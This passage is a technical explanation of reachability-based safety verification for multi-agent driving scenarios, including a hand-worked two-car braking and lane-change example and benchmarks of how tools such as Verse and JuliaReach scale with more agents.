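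The violation may be real. A rule that works on a straight road can fail on a curve, for example if it measures the gap along a fixed axis instead of along the lane. But curves also make boxes less precise. Suppose a car's position along its lane is uncertain by 6 m. On a straight lane parallel to an axis, the box is 6 m long and narrow. Where the lane runs at 45° to the axes, the smallest box around the possible positions is a square with sides of 4.2 m, and two of its corners are 3 m from the centre of the lane. If the lanes are 3 m apart, the box reaches the middle of the next lane, although the car never leaves its own. Li and colleagues base their verdict on the computed sets and do not report a run in which the cars collide, so it is unclear whether the violation is real or results from the imprecise boxes.

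In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with different engines and sensors:

| Map | Engine | Sensor | Discrete states explored | Time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | DryVR | Exact | 5 | 6.2 | Safe |
| Curved | DryVR | Exact | 4 | 9.2 | Violation reported |
| Curved | DryVR | Noisy | 1 | 3.5 | Violation reported |
| Curved | NeuReach | Exact | 1 | 79.6 | Violation reported |

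The noisy run was quick because it stopped at the first failed assertion. A "safe" verdict requires computing the complete tree, so its running time is not comparable with that of a run that ended early. Stopping early may also leave other violations undetected until the user fixes the first one.

The NeuReach run probably raised a false alarm. It reported a violation in the first discrete state, where DryVR found none with the same sensor. If DryVR's tube contains every reachable state, no real violation can occur there.

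The noisy run also failed in the first state, before any lane change, so it did not find the violation that follows the merge. Noise can delay a lane change, which may let the red car get too close to the car ahead. Another possible cause is that Verse tested the assertion on the boxes it had enlarged for the noisy guards, which would require a larger separation than the user specified.

### What a "safe" verdict leaves uncovered

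A "safe" verdict covers only the time up to the horizon. If two cars are approaching each other when the analysis stops, they may collide a second later. The horizon should therefore be long enough to cover the whole manoeuvre, including the time the agents need to settle afterwards.

A safety verdict covers only the starting states in the initial set. In the overtaking scenario, Fan and colleagues proved safety when car B starts between 14 and 16 and found a violation when it starts between 4 and 6.5. Neither result covers the positions in between. Starting B further ahead is not always safer. A simplified version of the scenario was safe with B starting between 15 and 17 but unsafe with B starting between 30 and 40. Car A changes modes on a schedule that does not adapt to B's position, so with a larger gap it may return to its lane before it has passed B.

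A "safe" verdict carries over to any system whose possible behaviours are all among those verified. Fan and colleagues verified a car that may begin emergency braking at any time between 0.5 and 4.5 seconds. The real system has two sensors, which trigger braking between 1 and 2 seconds or between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. Both windows lie inside the larger one, so the real system needs no separate analysis.

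Differences between the model and the vehicle are harder to rule out. In the three-car scenario, the other two cars never brake or change lane, so the proof does not apply to traffic in which they might. A real car may also have worn tyres or a delayed brake response that the simulator omits, or make perception errors that the sensor function does not cover. Engineers can test some of these assumptions by recording real drives and checking whether they stay inside the computed tube. If a drive leaves the tube, something in the model or the analysis is wrong, even if nothing dangerous happened.

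A bound learned by DryVR may also be wrong. The soundness theorem by Fan and colleagues requires bounds that hold for all pairs of runs, but their sampling result covers only most of the sampled distribution. Together, the two results therefore do not give a probability that the verdict is correct.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of bounds. One of Verse's published scenarios has seven cars and 37 discrete states, so learning a bound for each agent in each state requires 259 bounds. If each has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 26%. In theory, lowering this total to 0.1% takes fairly little extra computation, because the published formula then requires about 1,250 independent points per bound instead of 691. But each bound may still be wrong for a small share of points.

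New simulations of the whole scenario provide a check that doesn't depend on the learned bounds. If 3,000 runs from random starting states all satisfy the assertions, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of starting states lead to a violation. This doesn't rule out a rare collision. Proving safety requires an engine with guaranteed bounds, which usually means having equations for the motion.

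### Extending the result to unlimited time

A *fixed-point check* can remove the time limit. Suppose a set of states R contains the initial set, every run that starts in R is back in R after one step, and no such run becomes unsafe during the step. Then every step starts in R, so the system stays safe forever.

In an execution tree, the algorithm can drop a new vertex ⟨S, d⟩ if an earlier vertex has the same global mode and a set that contains S, because the earlier vertex already covers everything that can follow from the new one. If the algorithm runs out of vertices to explore, the result holds for unlimited time. This works only if the flow and the decision rules do not depend on absolute time.

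Fan and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated sequences of modes. Suppose a sequence ends in the mode where it began, and every state reachable at its end lies inside its initial set. Each repetition then starts from states the analysis has already covered, so the sets computed for the first pass also cover every repetition.

Fan and colleagues applied this to the engine, which alternates between normal and power-up mode. The computed air-fuel ratio was between 14.68 and 14.71 when the engine first entered power-up mode, and between 14.69 and 14.70 one cycle later. The other variables also stayed within their earlier ranges, so the analysis of one cycle covers all later ones. As a check, they also analysed a longer sequence directly and found it safe.

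The engine passes the check because its controller pulls the ratio back towards the same value. Many traffic scenarios lack this effect. A car on a straight road never returns to its starting position, so the check would have to use the distances between cars instead. Drones on a figure-eight track do return, but if their speeds are constant and only approximately known, the uncertainty about their relative position grows with every lap, so the set at the end of a lap no longer fits inside the initial one.

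Verse did not include fixed-point checks in 2023, though Li and colleagues noted that they could be added. Combining them with DryVR's learned bounds would be risky, because small errors add up over unlimited time. If 0.1% of runs left the computed set on each lap, about 63% would leave it at least once in 1,000 laps.

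## A two-car example worked by hand

The whole procedure, from initial set to verdict, can be worked by hand for two cars on a straight road. The scenario is invented and uses round numbers. A follower drives at 10 m/s and starts between 0 and 2 m along the road. A leader in the same lane drives at a constant 4 m/s and starts between 30 and 31 m. Positions refer to the follower's front bumper and the leader's rear bumper, so the difference between them is the free space, or gap. The gap starts between 28 and 31 m and shrinks by 6 m every second.

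The follower checks the gap every 0.5 seconds, starting at time zero. If the gap is at most a certain threshold, the follower must do one of two things:

- **Brake.** It slows down at 3 m/s² until it matches the leader's speed. This takes 2 seconds, in which the follower covers 14 m and the leader 8 m, so the gap shrinks by another 6 m.
- **Change lane.** It keeps its speed and is out of the lane after 1.5 seconds. In that time the follower covers 15 m and the leader 6 m, so the gap shrinks by another 9 m.

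The rule does not determine which of the two manoeuvres the follower performs, so both must be safe. The follower finishes any manoeuvre it begins. The safety condition is that the gap stays at least 2 m while both cars are in the same lane. Every manoeuvre below ends within the 6-second horizon.

The analysis alternates between flow and jumps, as in the execution tree described earlier. Its time step equals the follower's checking interval, so testing the guard only at the end of each step reproduces the controller exactly.

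### Threshold 12: an unsafe lane change

With a threshold of 12 m, the tree does not split in the first 2.5 seconds, at the end of which the gap is between 13 and 16 m. At 3 seconds the gap is between 10 and 13 m, so it could be on either side of the threshold, and the tree splits. In the table, a square bracket means the set includes the endpoint, and a round bracket means it does not.

| Node | Parent | Time (s) | Follower | Gap at that time (m) | Smallest gap afterwards (m) | Result |
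|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | cruises | [28, 31] | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | brakes | [10, 12] | 4 | Safe |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | changes lane | [10, 12] | 1 | Unsafe |
| 4 | 1 | 3.0 | keeps cruising | (12, 13] | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | brakes | (9, 10] | above 3 | Safe |
| 6 | 4 | 3.5 | changes lane | (9, 10] | above 0 | Unsafe |

A single run confirms that the violation is real. If the follower starts at 2 m and the leader at 30 m, they are at 32 and 42 m after 3 seconds. The follower changes lane, and 1.5 seconds later the cars are at 47 and 48 m, only 1 m apart.

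The most dangerous starting gaps are those just above 30 m, not the smallest ones. With a starting gap of exactly 30 m, the gap at 3 seconds is 12 m, so the follower begins the lane change and ends up 3 m behind the leader. With a starting gap of 30.01 m, the follower measures 12.01 m and waits another half a second, then begins the lane change at a gap of 9.01 m and ends up 1 cm behind the leader. The lane change violates the condition for every starting gap below 29 m or above 30 m, which together make up half of the rectangle of starting positions.

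Braking is safe in both branches. A designer could therefore keep the 12 m threshold and remove the lane change, or keep both manoeuvres and raise the threshold.

### Threshold 15: a safe rule

With a threshold of 15 m, the first split comes at 2.5 seconds:

| Node | Parent | Time (s) | Follower | Gap at that time (m) | Smallest gap afterwards (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | cruises | [28, 31] | – | – |
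| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | brakes | [13, 15] | 7 | Safe |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | changes lane | [13, 15] | 4 | Safe |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | keeps cruising | (15, 16] | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 3.0 | brakes | (12, 13] | above 6 | Safe |
| 6 | 4 | 3.0 | changes lane | (12, 13] | above 3 | Safe |

Every branch ends with a gap above 3 m, so the system is safe.

The same reasoning works for any threshold T. At the last check before the follower acts, the gap is still above T. The cars then close 3 m before the manoeuvre begins, so it starts with a gap above T − 3. A lane change ends with a gap above T − 12, so a threshold of 14 m or more is safe. A follower that could only brake would end with a gap above T − 9 and would need a threshold of only 11 m.

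A threshold of 13 m shows why a few simulations are not enough. The lane change leaves gaps of 4, 2, 3 and 4 m when simulated from the four corners of the rectangle of starting positions, and 2.5 m from the centre. All five runs pass, but the rule is unsafe. If the follower starts at 1.9 m and the leader at 30 m, the gap at 2.5 seconds is 13.1 m. The follower waits, changes lane when the gap is 10.1 m, and ends up 1.1 m behind the leader.

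Mitra (2026) derives a similar threshold for automatic emergency braking in a university lecture, *Principles of Safe Autonomy*. A car that brakes from speed v at rate a stops within v/a seconds and covers at most v²/a metres. If the leader never moves backwards, a threshold above v²/a should therefore prevent a collision. For the follower here, v²/a is about 33 m, which is more than any of the starting gaps.

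This threshold is so much larger partly because the bound on the braking distance is crude, and partly because the threshold allows for a leader that stops instantly. The "safe" verdict for the 15 m threshold depends on the leader keeping its speed of 4 m/s. If the leader stopped instantly, the follower could hit it, because the follower needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s and begins braking at a gap of 15 m or less.

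Mitra's proof also leaves out the distance the cars close between two checks. It takes the gap at first detection to be above the threshold, but by definition that gap is at or below the threshold. The crude bound on braking distance usually makes up for this, but not if the car is slow enough to stop within one time step. The threshold can then be shorter than the distance covered between two checks, so the car can hit the leader before detecting it.

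### Storing each car's position in its own box

The tables above track the gap directly. A tool that stores a separate range for each car must compute the gap from the two ranges, which loses some precision.

At 2.5 seconds, the follower is between 25 and 27 m and the leader is between 40 and 41 m. The states where cruising continues, with a gap above 15 m, form a triangle that covers a quarter of this rectangle. The smallest box around the triangle has the follower between 25 and 26 m and the leader between 40 and 41 m. One corner of the box has the follower at 26 m and the leader at 40 m, so the box includes gaps down to 14 m. Half a second later, the smallest gap in the box is 11 m, and a lane change leaves a gap of 2 m.

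The triangle does not include its edge at 15 m, so strictly the bound is just above 2 m. A tool that stores the box with its edges gets exactly 2 m. Both results pass, but with no margin, so a tool that rounds outward would get slightly less than 2 m and report a violation.

The box underestimates the gap by 1 m because the leader's position is uncertain by 1 m. If the leader could start anywhere between 30 and 32 m, the box would underestimate the gap by 2 m and give a final gap of 1 m, although the true gap would stay above 3 m.

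A model with the gap as a variable would avoid this loss, but Verse cannot express such a model if the cars are separate agents. A star set would also avoid it. For sets with curved boundaries, *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes a shape that can represent the intersection with a guard exactly, even if the guard is curved.

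### Not splitting the set at all

A simpler analysis sends the whole box into every branch whenever the box partly overlaps the guard. At 2.5 seconds, the set that keeps cruising still contains gaps of 13 to 16 m. By 3 seconds those gaps have shrunk to 10 to 13 m, and a lane change started at 10 m leaves a gap of 1 m, so the analysis reports a violation.

This is a false alarm. A cruising follower with a gap of 10 m at 3 seconds must have had one of 13 m at 2.5 seconds, and the rule would have made it act at 13 m.

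Splitting the initial set can remove the false alarm. Verse's troubleshooting guide describes a function called `verify_refine`, which keeps dividing the initial set into smaller parts until all of them are safe. In this example, one cut is enough if it divides the right variable:

| Part of the initial set | Gap at 2.5 s (m) | Overlap with the guard | Smallest final gap computed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
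| Follower from 0 to 1 m | 14 to 16 | partial | 2 |
| Follower from 1 to 2 m | 13 to 15 | full | 4 |
| Leader from 30 to 30.5 m | 13 to 15.5 | partial | 1 |
| Leader from 30.5 to 31 m | 13.5 to 16 | partial | 1.5 |

Halving the follower's range makes both parts pass. In the second part the whole box lies inside the guard, so no states keep cruising. Halving the leader's range instead makes neither part pass, and a refinement procedure that always divided that range would never finish. Even if the leader started at exactly 30.1 m, the follower's range of 2 m would give gaps from 13.1 to 15.1 m at 2.5 seconds. The box would still only partly overlap the guard, and the computed final gap would be 1.1 m.

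### If the follower may ignore the rule

So far the jumps have been urgent. If they are permissive, the follower may act at a later check or not at all. A follower that never acts comes within 2 m of the leader between 4.33 and 4.83 seconds, and hits it between 4.67 and 5.17 seconds.

The lane change is unsafe if the follower ignores even one check, because the manoeuvre can then begin at any gap above 9 m and may leave almost no space. Braking still leaves more than 3 m in that case, but it becomes unsafe if the follower ignores two checks. A threshold of 17 m would make both manoeuvres safe with one ignored check.

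As with the JuliaReach lane-change model of Li and colleagues, splitting the initial set cannot remove the violation, because the permissive model does allow it. The remedy is to correct the model if the real follower always obeys its rule, or to change the design if the follower can miss a check.

The analysis that never splits the set has a related flaw, in that it lets a car with a gap of 13 m keep cruising at 2.5 seconds, as if the jump were permissive at that check. It therefore gives a final gap of 1 m, the same as for a follower that starts 28 m behind the leader and does not act at the first check where it should.

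### A noisy gap sensor

Now suppose the jumps are urgent again but the follower's reading of the gap can be off by up to 1 m either way. The follower may act if the true gap is at most 16 m, because it could then read 15 m or less. It is certain to act only if the true gap is at most 14 m.

The first possible decision is now at 2 seconds, when the gap is between 16 and 19 m. Only a car with a gap of exactly 16 m can act then. At 2.5 seconds every car may act, but those with a gap above 14 m may also wait. At 3 seconds the cars that waited have gaps above 11 m and up to 13 m, and they must act. The lane change leaves more than 2 m, so the system is still safe.

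With a measurement error of up to 2 m, a follower may wait at any true gap above 13 m. Suppose the follower starts at position 1.9 m and the leader at 30 m, so that the true gap is 13.1 m at 2.5 seconds. If the follower measures this gap as 15.1 m, it waits, changes lane when the true gap is 10.1 m, and ends up 1.1 m behind the leader, which is a real violation.

An error of up to e metres raises the safe threshold from 14 m to (14 + e) m, so a threshold of 15 m is safe only if the error is at most 1 m.

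The three ways of handling the guard give different results as the noise increases. Each entry in the table is the smallest final gap in metres:

| Sensor error | Exact split | Each car boxed after the split | No split | True verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 3 | 2 | 1 | Safe |
| Up to 1 m | above 2 | 1 | 1 | Safe |
| Up to 2 m | above 1 | 1 | 1 | Unsafe |

With each car boxed, the check passes without noise but gives a false alarm with an error of 1 m, because the noise leaves too little margin for the box. The analysis without splitting computes 1 m in every row, so its correct report of a violation in the last row looks the same as its false alarms in the first two.

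### A wider initial set

Greater uncertainty about the follower's starting position makes the tree larger, but it does not make the system less safe. The table keeps the leader between 30 and 31 m, the threshold at 15 m and the sensor exact:

| Follower's start (m) | Starting gap (m) | Decision times (s) | Final branches | Exact split (m) | Each car boxed (m) | No split (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
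| 0 to 2 | 28 to 31 | 2.5, 3.0 | 4 | above 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 4 | 26 to 31 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 6 | above 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 to 8 | 22 to 31 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 8 | above 3 | 2 | −5 |

The last three columns give the smallest final gap, and a negative value means that the analysis reports a collision.

The exact minimum stays the same because it depends only on the threshold and the 3 m that the cars close between checks. A follower that starts further ahead reaches the threshold earlier, but it still acts at a gap above 12 m. The bound from boxing each car also stays at 2 m, because it depends on the leader's range, which has not changed. Without splitting, however, the follower with the smallest starting gap keeps cruising until 3 seconds, when the whole box is inside the guard. Every extra metre in the follower's range therefore reduces the computed final gap by a metre.

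Each decision time adds two final branches, one for braking and one for changing lane, so a controller that checks the gap more often produces more branches. If the follower checked every 0.01 seconds, the cars would close only 0.06 m between checks, and a lane change would leave a gap of more than 5.9 m. But with the original starting positions, the gap can reach 15 m at any time between 2.17 and 2.67 seconds, so the tree would have about 50 decision times instead of 2, and about 100 final branches instead of 4.

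*Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes the same growth for small time steps in general. Like Verse, other tools often merge the resulting sets to reduce computation, which adds unreachable states.

With checks every 0.5 seconds, merging the two lane-change nodes would reduce the number of final branches from 4 to 3. The follower begins its lane change either at 2.5 seconds, when it is between 25 and 27 m and the leader is between 40 and 41 m, or at 3 seconds, when it is between 30 and 31 m and the leader is between 42 and 43 m. The smallest box around both cases has the follower between 25 and 31 m and the leader between 40 and 43 m. It therefore includes a follower at 31 m behind a leader at 40 m, although the cars reach those positions half a second apart. A lane change from that 9 m gap leaves no space between the cars, so the merged analysis reports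 a collision even though the cars in the actual system always stay more than 3 m apart.

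## How the cost grows as agents are added

In the two-car example, only the follower made decisions, and its choice between two manoeuvres at two possible times produced four final branches. Real traffic has more decision-makers, and each one adds several kinds of computation, some of which grow much faster than others.

### Five counts

Suppose n cars drive on the two-lane road described earlier. Each has four continuous variables and, if it starts out cruising in a lane, four possible modes.

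| Quantity | Count | 3 cars | 6 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous variables | 4n | 12 | 24 |
| Global modes | 4^n | 64 | 4,096 |
| Decision sequences, if each car makes one two-way choice | 2^n | 8 | 64 |
| Orders, if all the cars jump at the same instant | n! | 6 | 720 |
| Separate jumps for one rule about "any other car" | n(n − 1) | 6 | 30 |

The number of continuous variables grows only in proportion to the number of cars. An engine can compute one car's tube at a time, so doubling the number of cars about doubles the work for the same stretch of driving.

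The amount of computation grows much faster for methods that work directly on the joint state space. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, for example, treats safety as a game and solves a differential equation over all joint states, usually on a grid. With 50 grid points per variable, one car needs 6.25 million points and two cars need 39 trillion. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method scales poorly with the number of agents. Splitting the problem into smaller ones often helps with a single agent, but generally not with several, because safety depends on their joint state. Propagating sets, as Verse and JuliaReach do, is faster, but errors accumulate and limit it to short horizons.

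The number of global modes is the product of the cars' mode counts, because each car's mode can occur with every combination of the others' modes. The number of jumps in the joint automaton grows faster, since each car's jump appears once for every combination of the others' modes. In a navigation benchmark used by Kundu and colleagues, each object moves across a grid of nine cells and has one mode per cell. Their counts for n objects fit 9^n modes and 21n · 9^(n−1) jumps. Two objects have 81 modes and 378 jumps, and five have 59,049 modes and 688,905 jumps.

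The number of decision sequences depends on the total number of choices, regardless of which agents make them. Six cars that each choose once between two options produce 64 sequences, and so does one car that chooses six times. Lengthening the horizon can therefore add as much computation as adding agents. *Approximate Partial Order Reduction* (Fan, Huang and Mitra, 2016) describes the same exponential growth in the number of executions as they get longer. Zhu's verification of two thermostats ended with 512 branches, as many as nine successive two-way choices would produce, and took 274 seconds.

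The different orders arise because Verse's agents jump one at a time. If three cars react at the same instant, they can be processed in six orders. All six lead to the same state if no agent's jump affects what another observes, but the published algorithm still adds separate vertices for each order and has no step that merges duplicates.

Jumps can occur in fewer orders when some have to wait for others. In a small example by Kundu and colleagues, three objects must make some of their jumps together. Fourteen paths with at most five jumps lead to the unsafe mode, and they contain only two different sets of five jumps, each in seven orders. If the jumps were independent, each set would have 120 orders.

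When jumps happen at different times, their order can also affect the continuous variables. *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (2022) gives the example of two independent actions that each reset a different clock. After both actions, the clock that was reset last has the lower value. The two orders lead to different sets of states, so an analysis cannot simply drop one of them.

The last row of the table matters for tools that require convex guards. As described earlier, such a tool needs a separate jump for each car that a rule about "any other car" could refer to. The 351 jumps that Li and colleagues counted for four braking vehicles fit the formula

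((N − 1)² + N) · 3^(N−1).

Each of the N − 1 followers has a braking jump for every other vehicle, and all N vehicles have a jump for coming to a stop. Each of these jumps is repeated for all 3^(N−1) combinations of the other vehicles' modes, so the total is [(N − 1)² + N] · 3^(N−1). If followers react only to the vehicle directly in front, the total falls to (2N − 1) · 3^(N−1), which for four vehicles gives the 189 jumps reported for the simpler model. For ten vehicles, the two formulas give about 1.8 million and 374,000 jumps.

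In Verse, such a rule is still a single guard, so the number of jumps stays the same, but the guard gets longer with every added car. Checking the rule for all n cars still takes n(n − 1) comparisons.

### Why exploring only reached modes is not enough

Because Verse builds its tree one jump at a time, global modes that the computed sets never reach cost nothing, however many there are.

The execution tree can still have more nodes than there are global modes. Two branches may reach the same global mode with different sets of states because the agents jumped at different times or in a different order, and the tree keeps both branches.

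Copies of the two-car example show how large the difference can get. Suppose n pairs of cars, all with the 15 m threshold, drive on separate roads, so no pair affects another. Each follower has three modes: cruising, braking and changing lane. It brakes or changes lane at either 2.5 or 3 seconds, so each pair has four outcomes and n pairs have 4^n combined outcomes.

Followers that act at the same instant can also do so in any order. Suppose j of the n followers act at 2.5 seconds and the rest at 3 seconds. There are n!/(j!(n − j)!) ways to choose the first group, j! ways to order it and (n − j)! ways to order the second group, so each value of j gives n! sequences. Since j can range from 0 to n and each follower chooses between two manoeuvres, the tree has (n + 1) · n! · 2^n final branches.

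| Pairs of cars | Global modes | Combined outcomes | Final branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 81 | 256 | 1,920 |

Four separate analyses would prove the same thing with only 16 final branches in total. In this example, the system can reach every global mode, so exploring only the reached modes doesn't reduce the work.

Kundu and colleagues found similar differences when they tested SpaceEx, which also creates only the parts of the joint automaton that it reaches. They stopped each run after 20 minutes:

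| System | Components | Global modes | SpaceEx time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered oscillator, unsafe | 65 | 4 | 3.01 |
| Navigation, safe | 2 | 81 | 9.88 |
| Navigation, safe | 3 | 729 | over 1,200 |
| FDDI network, safe | 8 | 1,679,616 | 0.014 |
| FDDI network, unsafe | 8 | 1,679,616 | 142.3 |

The oscillator has the most components, but nearly all of them are filters that never change mode. FDDI is a protocol for fibre-optic networks in which each station waits for a signal from the previous one before it transmits, so few jumps are possible at any moment. The navigating objects can mostly move without waiting for each other, and they reach many combinations of cells in many orders. The benchmark also raised the limit on the number of jumps from four to six with the third object, which made the problem harder.

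The two FDDI rows list the same number of components and global modes, but one run took about 10,000 times as long as the other. The size of the joint automaton is therefore a poor predictor of running time for a tool that explores the automaton on demand.

### A line of braking vehicles

For their 2026 article, Li and colleagues designed two tests in which the number of global modes grows quickly. In the first, N vehicles drive in a line. Each has a position, a speed and three modes: Cruise, Brake and Stopped. The lead vehicle starts braking at 2 m/s² at time zero. Every other vehicle brakes at the same rate once some vehicle ahead is within 18 m, so the braking spreads backwards along the line. The assertion requires each vehicle to stay at least 1 m behind the one in front.

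They ran Verse and JuliaReach on the same problem and recorded the smallest separation that each tool could guarantee. Both tools found every case safe:

| Vehicles | Global modes | Modes Verse visited | Verse time (s) | JuliaReach time (s) | Verse separation (m) | JuliaReach separation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1.84 | 77.5 | 11.13 | 11.88 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 6.22 | 242.6 | 7.70 | 11.90 |
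| 4 | 81 | 11 | 21.50 | 446.8 | 4.26 | 11.97 |

The number of modes visited by N vehicles fits the formula 1 + N(N + 1)/2. The vehicles begin braking in order and stop in order, so the global mode depends only on how many have begun to brake and how many have stopped. The formula also requires at least one vehicle to be braking at every moment until all have stopped. If the pattern continued, ten vehicles would visit 56 of 59,049 possible modes.

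Verse's running time grew much faster than the number of visited modes. Each added vehicle multiplied the time by about 3.4, and the time per visited mode rose from 0.46 to 1.95 seconds. Part of the increase in time per mode comes from computing more tubes per mode. The rest may come from branches that reach the same mode at different times, since the table counts each mode only once.

Verse was 42 times as fast as JuliaReach with two vehicles, 39 times with three and 21 times with four. The speed ratio fell as vehicles were added, but three sizes are too few to predict whether it would keep falling.

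### Why the guaranteed separation shrinks

Li and colleagues give the true separation as 11.5 to 12.9 m. The separation Verse guarantees is close to this for two vehicles but falls by about 3.4 m with each added vehicle. As in the two-car example, the loss comes from storing each vehicle's states in a separate box.

The computed range of stopping positions widens along the line because Verse also computes braking times from the boxes. A follower brakes when the gap ahead falls to 18 m. The boxes include gaps both smaller and larger than the real ones, so the computed gap can reach 18 m earlier or later than the real gap could. This makes the follower's braking time and stopping position more uncertain. The vehicle behind it starts from this wider range and adds to it in the same way.

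The published test ends at four vehicles. If the guaranteed separation fell by another 3.4 m with a fifth vehicle, it would be about 0.8 m, and Verse would report a violation of the 1 m requirement even though the vehicles would stay more than 11 m apart. The five-vehicle analysis would take only about 75 seconds if running time kept growing at the current rate. This extrapolation suggests that false alarms could limit the size of the platoon before running time does.

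JuliaReach avoids most of this loss because its sets record how the vehicles' positions depend on each other. All three of its figures are above 11.5 m, the lower end of the range given for the true separation. This is a little puzzling, because a guaranteed minimum cannot be larger than a separation that really occurs, and the article doesn't explain what the range covers. The difference is less than half a metre, so it does not affect the verdict.

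### Two cars changing lanes

The second test puts two cars on the three-lane road from the earlier discussion of urgent jumps. Their steering model is more realistic than that of the platoon vehicles. The commanded steering angle for every lane change is 0.73 radians, but the controller can turn the wheels by only 0.61, so the steering is at its limit during each manoeuvre.

| | Verse | JuliaReach |
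|---|---|---|
| Modes or locations | 5 visited | 11,025 in the automaton |
| Jumps in the automaton | not built in advance | 122,580 |
| Time (s) | 5.62 | 241.4 |
| Peak memory (MB) | 356 | 2,763 |

The number of locations, 11,025, is 105 squared, which suggests 105 locations per car. If so, a third car would make about 1.16 million. Verse would not have to build that automaton, and the computation Verse needs would depend on how many new situations the third car could cause.

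The first row of the table gives the modes that Verse visited during the analysis, but for JuliaReach it gives every location the model had to contain, whether or not the analysis reached it. Li and colleagues generated the JuliaReach model with a program and excluded JuliaReach's compilation time, so the reported times do not include the work of writing such a large automaton.

The lane-change test has only one size, so it doesn't show how the times grow. It also reports no guaranteed separation. Only the platoon test measures how precision changes as agents are added.

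### Cars at an intersection

Zhu varied the number of agents over a wider range, at a four-way intersection where every car avoids collisions by the lane-change rule described earlier. The analysis covers 60 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. With two lanes in each direction and a single process, the results were:

| Cars | Nodes in the tree | Final branches | Time (s) | Time per node and car (s) |
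|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 23 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 20 | 6 | 92 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 91 | 20 | 524 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 91 | 20 | 584 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 91 | 20 | 670 | 0.82 |

Adding the seventh car made the analysis take almost six times as long and raised the number of final branches from 6 to 20. The eighth and ninth cars together added only 28% to the running time. They added no branches, presumably because they never came close enough to another car to cause a new decision.

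With six or more cars, Verse takes about 0.8 seconds per car at each node. This fits how it works, since it computes a tube for every car at each node, including cars whose mode has not changed. Going from seven to nine cars left the tree unchanged, and the time rose by about 29%, matching the increase in cars. The smaller trees took longer per node, perhaps because each node covered a longer stretch of driving.

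The number of lanes had almost no effect on the running time. With nine cars, the analysis took 670 seconds for two lanes and 653 seconds for five, and the tree had 91 nodes in both cases. Extra lanes add many global modes, but these cars did not reach enough of them to enlarge the tree. This is the clearest evidence in the thesis that exploring only the reached modes avoids the computation needed for the full product.

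Zhu's script sets the cars' directions, lanes and starting positions at random, so the sharp rise could come with the fourth car or the tenth in another arrangement. The number of cars alone is not enough to predict how long a new scenario will take to analyze.

The same pattern appears in the 2026 measurements by Li and colleagues, which they made on a faster computer:

| Scenario | Agents | Discrete states explored | Time (s) | Time per state and agent (s) |
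|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, three straight lanes | 2 | 5 | 3.80 | 0.38 |
| Cars, three straight lanes | 3 | 5 | 6.22 | 0.41 |
| Cars, five straight lanes | 7 | 37 | 90.41 | 0.35 |
| Drones, stacked corridors | 2 | 5 | 5.72 | 0.57 |
| Drones, stacked corridors | 3 | 7 | 12.16 | 0.58 |

A user could therefore time a small scenario with the same kind of agent and estimate the running time of a larger one, if the number of states were known. That number is hard to predict because it depends on which agents meet and on how many guards their computed sets touch. Memory was much less of a problem, as all the scenarios Li and colleagues measured in this series used between 356 and 515 MB.

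### How many agents the published results really cover

The seven-car scenario in the table above has the most agents of any scenario in the 2026 article. It took 323 seconds when Li and colleagues first reported it in 2023, and 90 seconds in 2026 on different hardware. Both runs had 37 discrete states, so the speedup did not come from exploring fewer of them.

Zhu specifies that only three of the seven cars in the example react to other cars to avoid collisions. The other four make no decisions and keep to their lanes at constant speed. They can still cause the three reacting cars to change lane, and each needs its own tube. An eight-car scenario that Li and colleagues verified in 2023 also has only three reacting cars.

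Having so few reacting cars greatly reduces the number of possible mode combinations. If a reacting car has one mode for each of the five lanes and one for each change from one lane to a neighbouring one, it has 13 modes. Three such cars have 2,197 combinations, and seven would have about 63 million. The number of branches need not grow in the same proportion, but we can't infer from the published time how Verse would handle seven reacting cars on this road. The intersection experiment is better evidence, since all its cars react.

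The abstract of Zhu's thesis describes a still larger experiment, with 12 agents and 133 transitions, as computing "reachsets". But the figures match a row in the thesis's table of simulations, where each car starts from a single state instead of a range, so the experiment does not prove safety for a set of initial states. It took about 30 minutes in a single process.

The largest intersection that Zhu verified had nine cars. Zhu used fewer cars for verification than for simulation, and half as many time steps, because the running times quickly rose to several hours.

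## Ways to reduce the cost

Some methods reduce the computation needed for each agent's reach tube or spread the work over several processors. Others shrink the execution tree or replace the joint analysis with several smaller ones.

### Exploring branches in parallel

Branches of the tree do not affect each other, so several processors can work on them at once. Zhu added parallel computation to Verse with Ray, a framework that runs Python functions in separate processes. The main process sends out every node it has and then waits for results. Each result may contain new child nodes, which the main process also sends out. Communication between processes takes time, so each process computes as many steps as it can before the next jump.

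The gain depends mainly on how much the tree branches:

| Scenario | Final branches | Parallel time (s) | Speedup over one process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 1 | 137 | 0.89 |
| Intersection, 3 cars | 2 | 23 | 0.84 |
| Intersection, 6 cars | 6 | 48 | 1.92 |
| Straight lanes, 7 cars | 7 | 229 | 2.15 |
| Intersection, 7 cars | 20 | 121 | 4.32 |
| Intersection, 9 cars | 20 | 155 | 4.32 |
| Two thermostats | 512 | 49 | 5.65 |

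The gearbox has only one branch, so there is no work to divide among processes. Starting the extra processes also takes time. For a small system with a single mode, the total time rose from 0.44 to 5.26 seconds, which suggests a fixed overhead of about 5 seconds.

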